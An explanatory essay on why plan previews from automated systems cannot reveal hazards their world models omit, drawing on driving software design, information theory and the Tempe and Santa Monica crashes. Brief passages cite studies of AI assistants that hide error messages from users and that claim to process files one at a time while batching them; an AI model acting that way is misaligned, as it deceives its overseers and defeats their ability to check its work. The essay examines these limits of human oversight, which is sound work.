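# Why plan previews cannot reveal errors the system's world model fails to represent

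## How a plan preview is made

A plan preview shows a person, before or during an automated system's action, what the system plans to do and usually what results it predicts. Examples include the line a car's screen draws along the road ahead and the translucent robot arm that performs a motion on an engineer's monitor before the real arm does. Some newer AI systems can forecast the results of their next action in a short video or a few sentences of text. The *reviewer* is the person who looks at the preview and can accept, stop or change the plan.

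Every preview draws on a *world model*, which is the system's internal description of its surroundings together with its rules for predicting what happens next. A second component, the *planner*, uses those predictions to choose an action. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that AI researchers apply the term to very different systems and have not agreed on what it means. It defines a world model as, roughly, a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next, built with finite computing power. The compression matters most here, because a model that fits inside a computer has to leave things out,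 and each stage between the actual street and the preview on the screen leaves out something different.

To follow those stages, suppose a car is driving at 17 mph towards a parked van, and a child behind the van is about to cross. This example resembles a real collision on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo taxi travelling at 17 mph struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she crossed from between two stopped vehicles. She reported minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

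### From measurements to a list of objects

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which separate modules handle sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes its results to the next.

The car first senses its surroundings. Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses three main instruments for this. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Cameras detect features such as traffic lights and construction zones, and radar measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain and fog. Each has gaps. Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that cameras depend on the light around them, so glare or darkness can leave them with little to record. Radar gives a much coarser picture than the other two. In the example, the van blocks the line of sight, so the child does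 not yet appear in the images or the point cloud. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that its car in Santa Monica first detected the child there as the child began to emerge from behind a tall SUV.

Perception then turns the measurements into a list of objects. One system that does this is Autoware, an open-source software package for self-driving vehicles. Its *Reference implementation* describes a detector that processes each frame and outputs objects, and a tracker that matches them from frame to frame, gives each an identity number and estimates its velocity. According to Autoware's interface documentation, each entry in the finished list holds the probability that the object exists, its class, position, motion, predicted paths and shape. The class comes from a fixed set of twelve labels listed in ROS's *ObjectClassification*: unknown, car, truck, bus,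 trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, and two more for things the vehicle can safely drive over or under.

So the van becomes a box with a label, a location and a speed of zero, and most of what the cameras recorded about it is lost. If its sliding door is open, a human driver might expect somebody to step out, but the entry has no field for an open door. Other omissions are deliberate. Autoware's *Perception component design* excludes grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags from the obstacles the vehicle must avoid, presumably so that the car doesn't stop unnecessarily for things like steam from a manhole.

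It also matters whether the child was ever in view. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) tests a braking system on two simulated versions of the van scene. In the first, the pedestrian is visible and then disappears behind the van. In the second, the van hides the pedestrian until the last moment. Software can handle the first version by memory, but in the second it has no earlier sighting to use. Waymo (2021) gives an example of using memory this way. When a car disappears behind a truck, Waymo's system keeps track of the possibility that the car is still there before merging.

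The world model contains more than the object list. Autoware also sends its planner a set of obstacle points, which are more primitive than objects, and an *occupancy grid map*, which marks free space and blind spots around the vehicle. A blind spot is a place where the system has no information and from which something could jump out. The patch of road behind the van can therefore appear in the world model as unknown ground, even though the child does not appear at all. The next two steps determine whether this affects the car's behaviour.

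### Predicting, then choosing

The prediction step assigns future paths to the objects on the list. It predicts that the parked van will stay where it is and that an oncoming cyclist will keep going. Waymo describes its software as predicting many possible paths for each road user. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) points out that many predictors consider only a single high-confidence forecast, handle rare events badly, and often make no allowance for people or vehicles emerging from hidden areas. Prediction therefore mostly discards unlikely futures, but it never generates a path for the child, who is not on the list.

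Planning with a model means trying actions out in the model before trying them on the road. The planner generates candidate actions, works out what the model predicts for each, gives every predicted outcome a score, and picks the best. Nyberg and colleagues write the score as a cost. At each instant of the planned motion there is a cost *c* that reflects safety, efficiency and comfort. The planner adds these up over the whole planning period and then adds a terminal cost *c<sub>f</sub>* for the situation the car ends up in:

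*J* = ∫ *c* d*t* + *c<sub>f</sub>*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car can either hold 17 mph past the van, with a penalty of 0, or slow to walking pace, with a penalty of 4 for the delay and the braking. A collision has a penalty of 1,000. If the model contains no one who could step out, holding speed has the lower penalty. Now suppose the model includes a 2 per cent chance that somebody steps out, and that only the slower car could stop in time. Holding speed then has an expected penalty of 20, so the change in the model makes slowing down the better choice, even though the street is the same in both cases.

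Engineers have several ways of including a possible hidden road user in the model. For example, the planner that Nyberg and colleagues built tracks both the road users it has observed and a set of possible states for those it cannot observe. At each step, it calculates everywhere a hidden road user could have moved to and removes the places that have since come into view. It then plans for the optimistic case in which nobody emerges, while ensuring that a safe fallback exists if somebody does. Nyberg and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation. The safety guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey the rules, and it assumes that the system correctly detects and tracks everything within its line of sight.

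Autoware's *Occlusion Spot* describes a rougher method. The module assumes that a pedestrian of a set size and speed will dart out from a blind spot, and slows the car before it gets there. The developers call the module a prototype and do not apply it everywhere, because they consider it unreasonable to allow for someone jumping out from behind every guardrail or moving vehicle. A car that braked for every place a person might be would be useless in a city, so somebody has to decide which possible hidden pedestrians it should allow for.

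This is part of the dispute over the Santa Monica crash. Waymo reports that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison seems to take the approach speed as given and to concern the braking after the child came into view. Five days after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into the wider question of whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked vehicles about (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

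Planning also discards a lot of information. The planner reduces each predicted future to a single number, chooses one candidate, and has no further use for the rest. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, the planner outputs a trajectory, typically ten seconds long with a point every tenth of a second, that gives the position and speed the vehicle should have at each point. The trajectory does not record how close the other candidates came to being chosen.

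### What reaches the screen

The display shows only a selection of all this, and there is a lot of choice in what to include. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day online study in which 74 people took simulated rides in an automated car. Most rides had graphics laid over the windscreen: coloured outlines of detected objects, symbols for what pedestrians were likely to do, the predicted paths of other vehicles, and the car's own planned path. The design had sixteen adjustable settings, seven of which switched an element on or off. One of the seven controlled whether to draw cars hidden behind buildings, which a vehicle can learn about by radio from other vehicles or from roadside equipment.

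Two passengers in identical cars could therefore see quite different pictures of the same world model. The researchers tuned the settings to improve people's ratings of trust, perceived safety, mental effort, acceptance and appearance, none of which measures how complete the picture is.

For the car and the van, a typical preview would show a grey box at the kerb, an open lane, and a smooth line running past the box. It would depict the model accurately, but even a more detailed preview could not show the child, because the model is the display's only source.

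### When the model is learned

In the chain so far, engineers decided what the world model contains by writing the twelve labels and the fields of each entry. A *learned* world model is a neural network that learns from training data what to keep.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a compact version. An encoder *E* turns a camera image *o* into a string of numbers *z* = *E*(*o*), called a *latent* code. A second network *h* uses that code and a candidate action *a* to predict the code for the next moment, *h*(*z*, *a*) = *ẑ*. Feeding each prediction back into *h* with the next action produces an imagined future several steps long. The planner scores the action sequence by comparing the last predicted code with the code for the goal. This is the same procedure as with the object list, except that no entry in the code is labeled "van".

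Other learned models predict images or sensor readings directly. Waymo (2026), for instance, runs simulated drives using a model that generates camera and lidar images. A person can view predicted images directly, whereas a latent code needs another network to make it visible. Latent codes are still popular for planning. *QQWorld* (2026) explains that predicting pixels means modelling visual detail that may be irrelevant to control, so imagining many futures takes a lot of computation. The survey *World Models* (2026) cautions that neither kind of model simulates reality perfectly or represents everything in it.

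Anyone can read an object list's specification and see that it has no field for an open door. A latent code has no such specification. Whether an open door affects its numbers depends on what training rewarded, and someone would have to run tests to find out.

Nebot and Berrio Perez date the decisive shift toward learned driving systems to 2024–2025, when "end-to-end" networks, which go from sensor data to steering and acceleration in one piece, began to outperform modular designs. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes systems that skip the perception and prediction steps altogether from systems that learn object detection as an auxiliary task. The first kind has no object list to draw on a screen, and although the second can supply one, the part of the network that chose the action may have relied on something else. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous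 Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design, in which a model passes learned codes between its parts and also produces explicit objects and road maps, partly so that a separate layer of software can check the planned trajectory before the car follows it.

### Kinds of preview, and what people want from them

The most familiar preview is the path on a driver's or passenger's screen, which usually shows a manoeuvre the car will make anyway. Other previews let a person reject the plan. Autoware can show an operator, either in the vehicle or connected remotely, a "candidate path", the route the vehicle will drive once the operator approves a manoeuvre such as a lane change or an entry into an intersection. It also reports reasons for the vehicle's current behaviour, such as the position of an obstacle causing a stop. An engineer can similarly preview a robot arm's motion, checking whether the drawn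 arm collides with the drawn table before switching on the motors.

A *consequence preview* shows predicted outcomes, not only an intended path. These previews matter most for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves on a phone, a computer or the web. *MobileWorldBench* (2025) sorts the underlying models by whether they generate the next screen as an image or describe it in words. A text preview might read, "Tapping this button deletes the folder and returns to the file list." This is quick to check, but text is the most heavily compressed form of preview because any detail the sentence doesn't mention is lost.

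People hope for three things from a preview. The most practical is to catch a bad plan while it is still easy to stop, which is the purpose of the operator's approval in Autoware. The second is to understand what the machine is doing, so that a sudden stop makes sense to the person in the seat. The third is trust that matches the system's actual reliability. Colley and colleagues explain that people may never use an automated car if they trust it too little, and may fall asleep when they should be watching the road if they trust it too much.

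The reviewed evidence on passengers is fairly encouraging. An earlier experiment by Colley's group found that showing the car's planned path increased trust, although showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. Studies in real vehicles also supported displaying detected objects and the planned path to keep trust at an appropriate level. But more trust is an improvement only where it is warranted. A preview showing a clear path past the parked van would reassure a passenger equally whether or not the child was there.

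## Why the preview cannot contain what the model lacks

In the parked-van example the display looks the same with or without the child, and the reason applies to every plan preview. Let *W* stand for the world, here the actual street, and *O* for what the sensors record of it. From *O* the system forms an estimate *B*, meaning everything in its world model at that moment, and from *B* it computes the display *D*:

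*W* → *O* → *B* → *D*

Suppose two streets are identical except that a child stands behind the van on one of them. If the system forms the same estimate of both streets, it produces the same display for both, because the display depends only on that estimate. The planned path is also the same, since the planner works from the same estimate. A reviewer who sees only the display therefore can't tell the two streets apart, and any rule they use for approving plans gives the same result on both.

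This limit applies however skilled or alert the reviewer is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the right information must be available and the person must then notice it and interpret it correctly. Training can help reviewers notice and interpret information, but they cannot notice an error in a preview that looks the same with or without it.

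The same problem arises when people rate an AI system's work and developers use the ratings to train it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. A log without errors may mean that the assistant left the computer untouched, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the message. Lang and colleagues prove that in some realistic cases, no amount of feedback from such a user is enough to determine what the user wants the system to achieve. An investigator could still find the hidden error message on the computer, but the car has no record of the child behind the van.

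### How much a display can carry

Two real streets rarely produce estimates that match to the last decimal place. The child might cast a faint shadow that shifts some number slightly. Information theory extends the argument to these cases by measuring uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Write *H*(*W*) for the uncertainty about the world before anyone looks, and *H*(*W* | *B*) for the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the estimate. The difference, *I*(*W*; *B*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W* | *B*), is the *mutual information*, or how much the estimate reveals about the world. The *data processing inequality* then states that

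*I*(*W*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *B*)

The inequality means that the display reveals no more about the world than the estimate does. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) proves this in a few lines. Anyone who knows *B* can work out *D*, so knowing both is no better than knowing *B* alone, and *H*(*W* | *B*) = *H*(*W* | *B*, *D*). Taking *B* away cannot reduce their uncertainty, so *H*(*W* | *B*, *D*) ≤ *H*(*W* | *D*). Subtracting both sides from *H*(*W*) gives the inequality.

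Sharper graphics, more camera angles or a longer forecast therefore cannot add knowledge of the street if the system computes them all from the same estimate. Chodrow (2017) writes in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data." He also notes that processing can improve visualisations. This matters because the inequality concerns an ideal reader, and no passenger could follow a raw object list as it updates. A good display can help a passenger take in more, up to the limit of what the estimate contains.

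A simple preview could leave out most of the world model and still keep everything in it that bears on whether to approve the plan. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. For example, the number of heads is as useful as the full list of tosses for judging whether a coin is biased.

The inequality limits what a reader can recover from a text, but it does not show how much information the text contains. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) applies it to AI assistants that promise to open files one at a time and then process the whole batch in a single call. Nine people who read only the assistants' text correctly identified none of the fifteen sessions in which the assistant had followed the instructions. Shin's conclusion that nobody could ever detect the difference from text alone also requires the premise that the text carries no trace of what the assistant did, which the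 inequality does not establish. The corresponding premise is much safer for the hidden child, because the van completely blocks the car's view of her.

### Five ways to lose a hazard

An *unrepresented hazard* is a real danger that the world model either omits or does not treat as dangerous. A hazard can be lost at several points between the street and the preview display, and what the preview shows depends on where it is lost.

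| Failure | Example | What the preview shows | What a fuller display would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sensed | The van hides the child | An empty road | Nothing |
| Sensed but not detected | The camera records the child, but the detector outputs no object | An empty road | Nothing |
| Detected but misclassified | The system labels the child as a plastic bag | A harmless object, or an empty road | More detail about the wrong object |
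| Classified but wrongly predicted | The system predicts that the child will wait at the kerb | A child whose path stays on the kerb | More detail about the wrong forecast |
| Represented but not drawn | The model contains the child, but a screen setting leaves her out | An empty road | The child |

A fuller display fixes the problem only in the last case. But to a passenger, that case can look exactly like the ones in which the model has nothing more to display.

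Testing in simulation can keep designers from noticing that a preview omits objects the sensors never detected. *Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system tested in simulation, whose planner receives the exact position of everything within 60 metres, including a pedestrian behind a parked truck whom a real vehicle would not detect. The paper therefore treats its scores as an upper bound on what the system could achieve with real sensors. A preview connected to such a simulator would show the hidden pedestrian, so anyone who evaluated it there would overestimate how well it works.

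Glare is a common cause of failed detection. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that detectors depend on the contrast between an object and its background, which glare reduces. When detection fails, the child is missing from the object list but may still be in the image, so there is a case for showing people the raw video as well.

Whether an object is "not detected" or just "not drawn" partly depends on thresholds. Suppose an object list like Autoware's keeps a detection with a 20 per cent probability of being real, but the screen draws only objects above 50 per cent. Lowering the screen's threshold to 10 per cent would then reveal it. If the detector discards the detection before it reaches the model, no display setting can show it.

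Misclassification is easier to catch when the display is specific. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, where the car explained its actions aloud. Passengers could notice the mistake when a specific explanation called a van a bus, but vague explanations concealed such errors. When specific explanations exposed more errors, passengers felt less safe and more anxious. That seems a reasonable reaction, but it gives designers who want passengers to feel comfortable a reason to keep the explanations vague.

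In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of an automated car crossing a junction without traffic lights. In about half of them, they corrupted the information that perception passed to the controller. Compared with uncorrupted runs, deleting a real vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, blanking out a whole region of the view multiplied them by 4.9, and adding a vehicle that did not exist multiplied them by 2.2. So the most dangerous errors were the two that leave nothing on a screen, while the phantom vehicle, which a screen would show, was less dangerous. The study covered one junction, with no pedestrians and a deliberately simple controller, so the exact ratios probably do not carry over to other settings. The ordering makes sense, though, because a car that reacts to a phantom will often stop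 or wait.

A single hazard can also pass through several of these failures within seconds, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### What an empty display is worth

An empty display is still evidence of safety, and the evidence is stronger the less often the system misses hazards. Suppose that 1 per cent of paths contain a hazard, that the system misses 1 per cent of hazards, and that it never reports a hazard that isn't there. Out of a million paths, 10,000 are hazardous, and the system misses 100 of them. The display is empty for those 100 paths and for the 990,000 safe ones, so a path with an empty display has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hazardous.

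Now suppose the sun is low and the system misses half of all hazards. The display is empty for the same 990,000 safe paths and for 5,000 dangerous ones, so the risk is about 1 in 200. The picture on the screen has not changed, but it now leaves a risk fifty times as high. In general, if a fraction *p* of paths are hazardous and the system misses a fraction *m* of hazards, the risk behind an empty display is

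*pm* / (1 − *p* + *pm*)

The screen shows neither *p* nor *m*. With the same numbers, the estimate in good light removes about 98 per cent of the initial uncertainty about whether the path is hazardous. In glare it removes about 44 per cent. By the data processing inequality, no display computed from the estimate can remove more than the estimate itself does.

A reviewer who knew the miss rate in glare could work out the 1 in 200 risk and might decide to slow down whenever the sun was low. Lang and colleagues make a similar point about their raters. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how a system behaves and how its environment works could judge its average performance correctly without watching it. But knowing the average doesn't help the reviewer identify which of the 200 empty displays fails to show a child who is there.

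Miss rates do vary this much in practice. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested how cars brake at night for a pedestrian dummy in different clothing and under different street lighting. The tests were for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that at 25 mph the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84 and 88 per cent of runs, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow when the dummy wore reflective strips, which people wear to be seen. The tests measured braking, so a car might have detected the dummy and failed at a later step, but the effect of clothing suggests that the failure was in perception.

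A more extreme case comes from *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of software that looks for people in aerial search-and-rescue images. One detector, run on 300 real photographs taken at dusk or at night, found 2 of the 759 people in them. At that miss rate, an empty display leaves the risk at about 1 in 100, the same as before anyone looked. Darkness explains only part of the failure, because the photographs showed lit city streets, and the people in them appeared at a different scale from those in the training images.

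### Why dangerous plans tend to look clean

The reviewer sees the path the planner chose after rejecting the candidates with a visible conflict, rather than a random path as in the example so far. This filtering makes the car safer, but it also changes which dangerous plans are left for the reviewer to find.

Suppose the model misses 1 per cent of a million hazards and, for simplicity, that each of these 10,000 leads to a dangerous plan with a clean preview. If the planner fails to avoid 1 per cent of the 990,000 hazards the model does represent, that adds 9,900 dangerous plans whose previews show the conflict. About half of the 19,900 dangerous plans therefore look clean. With a better planner that fails to avoid only 0.1 per cent of the represented hazards, 990 dangerous plans show the conflict, and about 91 per cent of the 10,990 dangerous plans look clean.

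The better planner nearly halves the number of dangerous plans, but it also reduces how much the reviewer can contribute. A perfect reviewer who relied on the preview could stop half of the weaker planner's dangerous plans, but only 9 per cent of the better planner's. Unless perception improves at least as fast as planning, the preview becomes a weaker safety check as the system gets better.

Choosing among options adds a further problem, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes for business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its value is overestimated. In the paper's example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have random errors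 with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

The effect weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07.

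The score a planner predicts for the plan it picks likewise tends to be too high. Suppose a delivery robot has ten possible paths, each blocked by a hazard, so it should stay where it is. If the model misses each hazard independently 1 per cent of the time, searching all ten paths gives a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10 per cent, that at least one looks clear. The planner then picks a dangerous path, and the preview shows it as clear. The chance is lower if the misses have a shared cause, such as glare across the whole scene, because the model then tends to miss all ten hazards or none. In experiments with learned world models, planners have exploited model errors in much the same way.

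A consequence preview is especially exposed to this because it forecasts how well a plan will turn out with the same model the planner used to choose the plan. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) criticise this practice in management research in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They collected 55 papers that used data to choose a policy, such as whom to offer a treatment, and found that all but two estimated the policy's benefits this way. They also show that large false benefits can appear even when all the usual defences hold, including that the model is accurate and well calibrated and that the evaluation splits the data into separate samples.

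Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pull harder where the estimate is less reliable. A planner could do the same, and its preview might then report a lower safety score. This would correct the scores on average, but the preview still could not show which hazard the model had missed.

### What a preview can reveal

Many plans are bad because of a fault in the goal or the scoring, not a missing hazard, and a reviewer can see such faults in the preview. If a passenger enters the wrong address, the route on the screen leads to the wrong place, and the passenger can see the mistake because they know where they meant to go. A preview of a robot arm might show it carrying a full cup over an open laptop. The model has both objects in the right place, but nobody gave the planner a penalty for risking the laptop. A reviewer can also see a poor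 choice among known objects, such as overtaking a cyclist with too little room.

Some errors in the model also show up in the preview. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a search for failures in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. In one simulated run, Apollo lost track of a pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new trajectory without the person in it. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it could not avoid a collision. A preview would have shown the figure vanishing and then reappearing, which real people do not do. The indistinguishability argument allows for this, because a reviewer who watches over time sees a series of displays, and two worlds are indistinguishable only if the whole series is the same in both. A few frames pass too quickly for a passenger to react, but an engineer replaying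 the recording could spot the problem.

In another run Apollo stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. A phantom like this appears on the screen as a box on the road, and anyone looking through the windscreen can see that the road is empty. That check uses a second source of information, which the argument so far has excluded. Chodrow states the data processing inequality with this condition attached, that it holds "in the absence of additional information sources". If *K* is what the reviewer knows independently of the display, the total becomes

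*I*(*W*; *D*, *K*) = *I*(*W*; *D*) + *I*(*W*; *K* | *D*)

The system's estimate limits the first term on the right but not the second, which is what the reviewer's own knowledge adds.

The display and the reviewer's knowledge can be more informative together than separately. Tulsiani gives an example with two coin tosses and a note recording whether they differ. Neither the second toss nor the note alone reveals anything about the first toss, but together they determine it. Similarly, a passenger who sees three pedestrians on the car's screen and four people at the crossing knows that the car has missed one, which neither observation alone would reveal.

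Reviewers also know things about streets in general. A parent looking at the preview might remember that school has just finished and that children get out of vans. She still can't distinguish the two streets, because this doesn't tell her whether a child is there today. But it might lead her to reject the plan on both and accept a slower ride even on days when nobody steps out. To distinguish them, she needs evidence about this particular van, such as feet visible beneath it. A remote operator who has only the preview lacks that evidence, though he can still be cautious near every parked van.

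## What a preview would have shown in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its software tracked her until the car hit her. The world model therefore included her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and placed her in the car's path only in the last second and a half. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software labelled her at each moment and where it predicted she would go, in enough detail to reconstruct what a plan preview would have drawn.

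The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was heading north after dark, in the right-hand lane of a lit street, at about 45 mph. One operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The woman was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand side of the road. There was no crosswalk where she was crossing.

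The last column below describes an imaginary screen that shows every object in the model, with its label and predicted path, and the car's planned path.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path | What the preview would have drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | A vehicle off to the left, and a clear path ahead |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | An unidentified object standing still |
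| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | A stopped vehicle |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | A vehicle driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane | A box whose label and path keep changing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | A stopped bicycle |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | A cyclist riding along the next lane |
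| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | An unidentified object, with the car's path bending round it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | A bicycle directly ahead |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | A bicycle directly ahead, with the car about to slow gradually |

For about four seconds, while the car covered more than 250 feet, the preview would have shown nothing in the car's way. The preview 1.5 seconds before impact might have been the most misleading, because it would have shown the car steering right to pass the obstacle. The woman was walking from left to right, so that path would have taken the car towards where she was heading. The car was also slowing slightly by then, which a viewer could have taken for a reaction to her, but it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

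### Why the software never predicted that she would cross

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, meaning the places where the software had detected it before. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, the software gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane.

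Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the woman as a new object with only one known position, which is not enough to calculate a speed. This is why "stationary" follows almost every new label in the table. When a label lasted a little longer, the software used the goal attached to it and predicted that she would travel along the lane like a car or a cyclist. In both cases, it failed to predict that she would walk across the road.

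The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the design made no allowance for jaywalking and the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if it kept labeling the person a pedestrian from one moment to the next.

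People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed in such places. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Their training included motorised pedestrian dummies. So Uber was preparing its operators for a hazard that its software design left out. Someone could have found this omission before the crash by comparing the training course with the software's list of goals.

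Of the five ways a system can lose a hazard, the Tempe crash mainly shows misclassification followed by a wrong prediction. A more detailed preview would have shown a nonexistent vehicle or cyclist in more detail.

Uber later replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when the label changed and allowed for jaywalking. According to Uber, this version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have braked early enough to prevent the crash. A preview based on it would have shown a person about to walk into the car's path. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had months to study, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle other surprises. But it suggests that the sensors had collected enough information and that the older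 software lost it while building the world model.

### The last second

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally placed the woman in the car's path and detected that a collision was imminent. A feature Uber called *action suppression* then delayed braking for one second.

The feature paused braking when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times gravitational acceleration, or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and it gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

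When the second ended, the car was still on course to hit the woman, and the permitted braking could not prevent it. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so 0.2 seconds before the collision the system sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

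During that one second, the model had the hazard in the right place, but the car gave no alert. This is the only one of the five failures that a better display can fix. Even an immediate alert would probably not have prevented the impact, because a person takes about a second to react, but it might have reduced the speed.

### What the operator was looking at

The car had no preview of the kind in the table, so the operator could not have been trusting one that showed a clear road. The car's tablet showed the route and the car's movement along it, and the operator could tap the screen to record unusual events.

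She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its data show no interaction and nothing that needed her input. Video from inside the car shows her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet, where she had put her phone. Records show that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down there. Her last glance there began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds, which is almost the whole period covered by the table.

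The NTSB therefore named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Nobody misread a preview in Tempe, so the crash is not evidence of how people respond to one.

The view through the windscreen would have been enough to alert the operator to the woman. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better than in the footage from the car's forward camera, where the woman only becomes visible about 2 seconds before the impact, shoes first. The NTSB cautions that the footage probably does not show what the operator could have seen. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. That officer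 was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone, so the distance is a generous estimate, but it is nearly twice the 350 feet at which the car's sensors first detected the woman.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The range allows for the bend in the road, since drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet away. The estimate looks cautious, if anything, because it reserves 2.1 seconds for stopping. A car braking that hard from 44 mph covers only about 70 feet, which it would otherwise cover in just over a second.

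Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried a second employee in the passenger seat, who used a laptop to monitor the car's path and record unusual events. Uber dropped this role after it introduced the tablet, which made recording events simpler, and using a single operator per car allowed it to run more cars. The laptop's view of the path would not have revealed the woman, but the second employee could have looked up and seen her. The NTSB adds that a colleague in the next seat reminds the driver of their responsibilities. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again.

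### Whether flickering labels would have helped

An operator watching the imaginary preview attentively would have seen the label on one box change 5.2 seconds before impact, again at 4.2 seconds, and then several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds. A real vehicle does not turn into a bicycle, so the changing labels would have been a sign that the software could not identify something on the road ahead.

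The box's position would have been an even better clue. Whatever its label, the box would have slid sideways from the turning lanes into the next lane and on towards the car's own. Someone crossing the road moves like that, unlike a vehicle or bicycle travelling in a lane. The software discarded the woman's earlier positions every time it changed her label, but a reviewer watching the screen would have remembered them and might have predicted the crossing when the planner did not.

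An operator who became suspicious 3.5 seconds before the impact would have had just enough time to look up, find the woman and brake. She would have had about 1.5 seconds to do this by the NTSB's estimate, or about 2.4 seconds based on the stopping distance.

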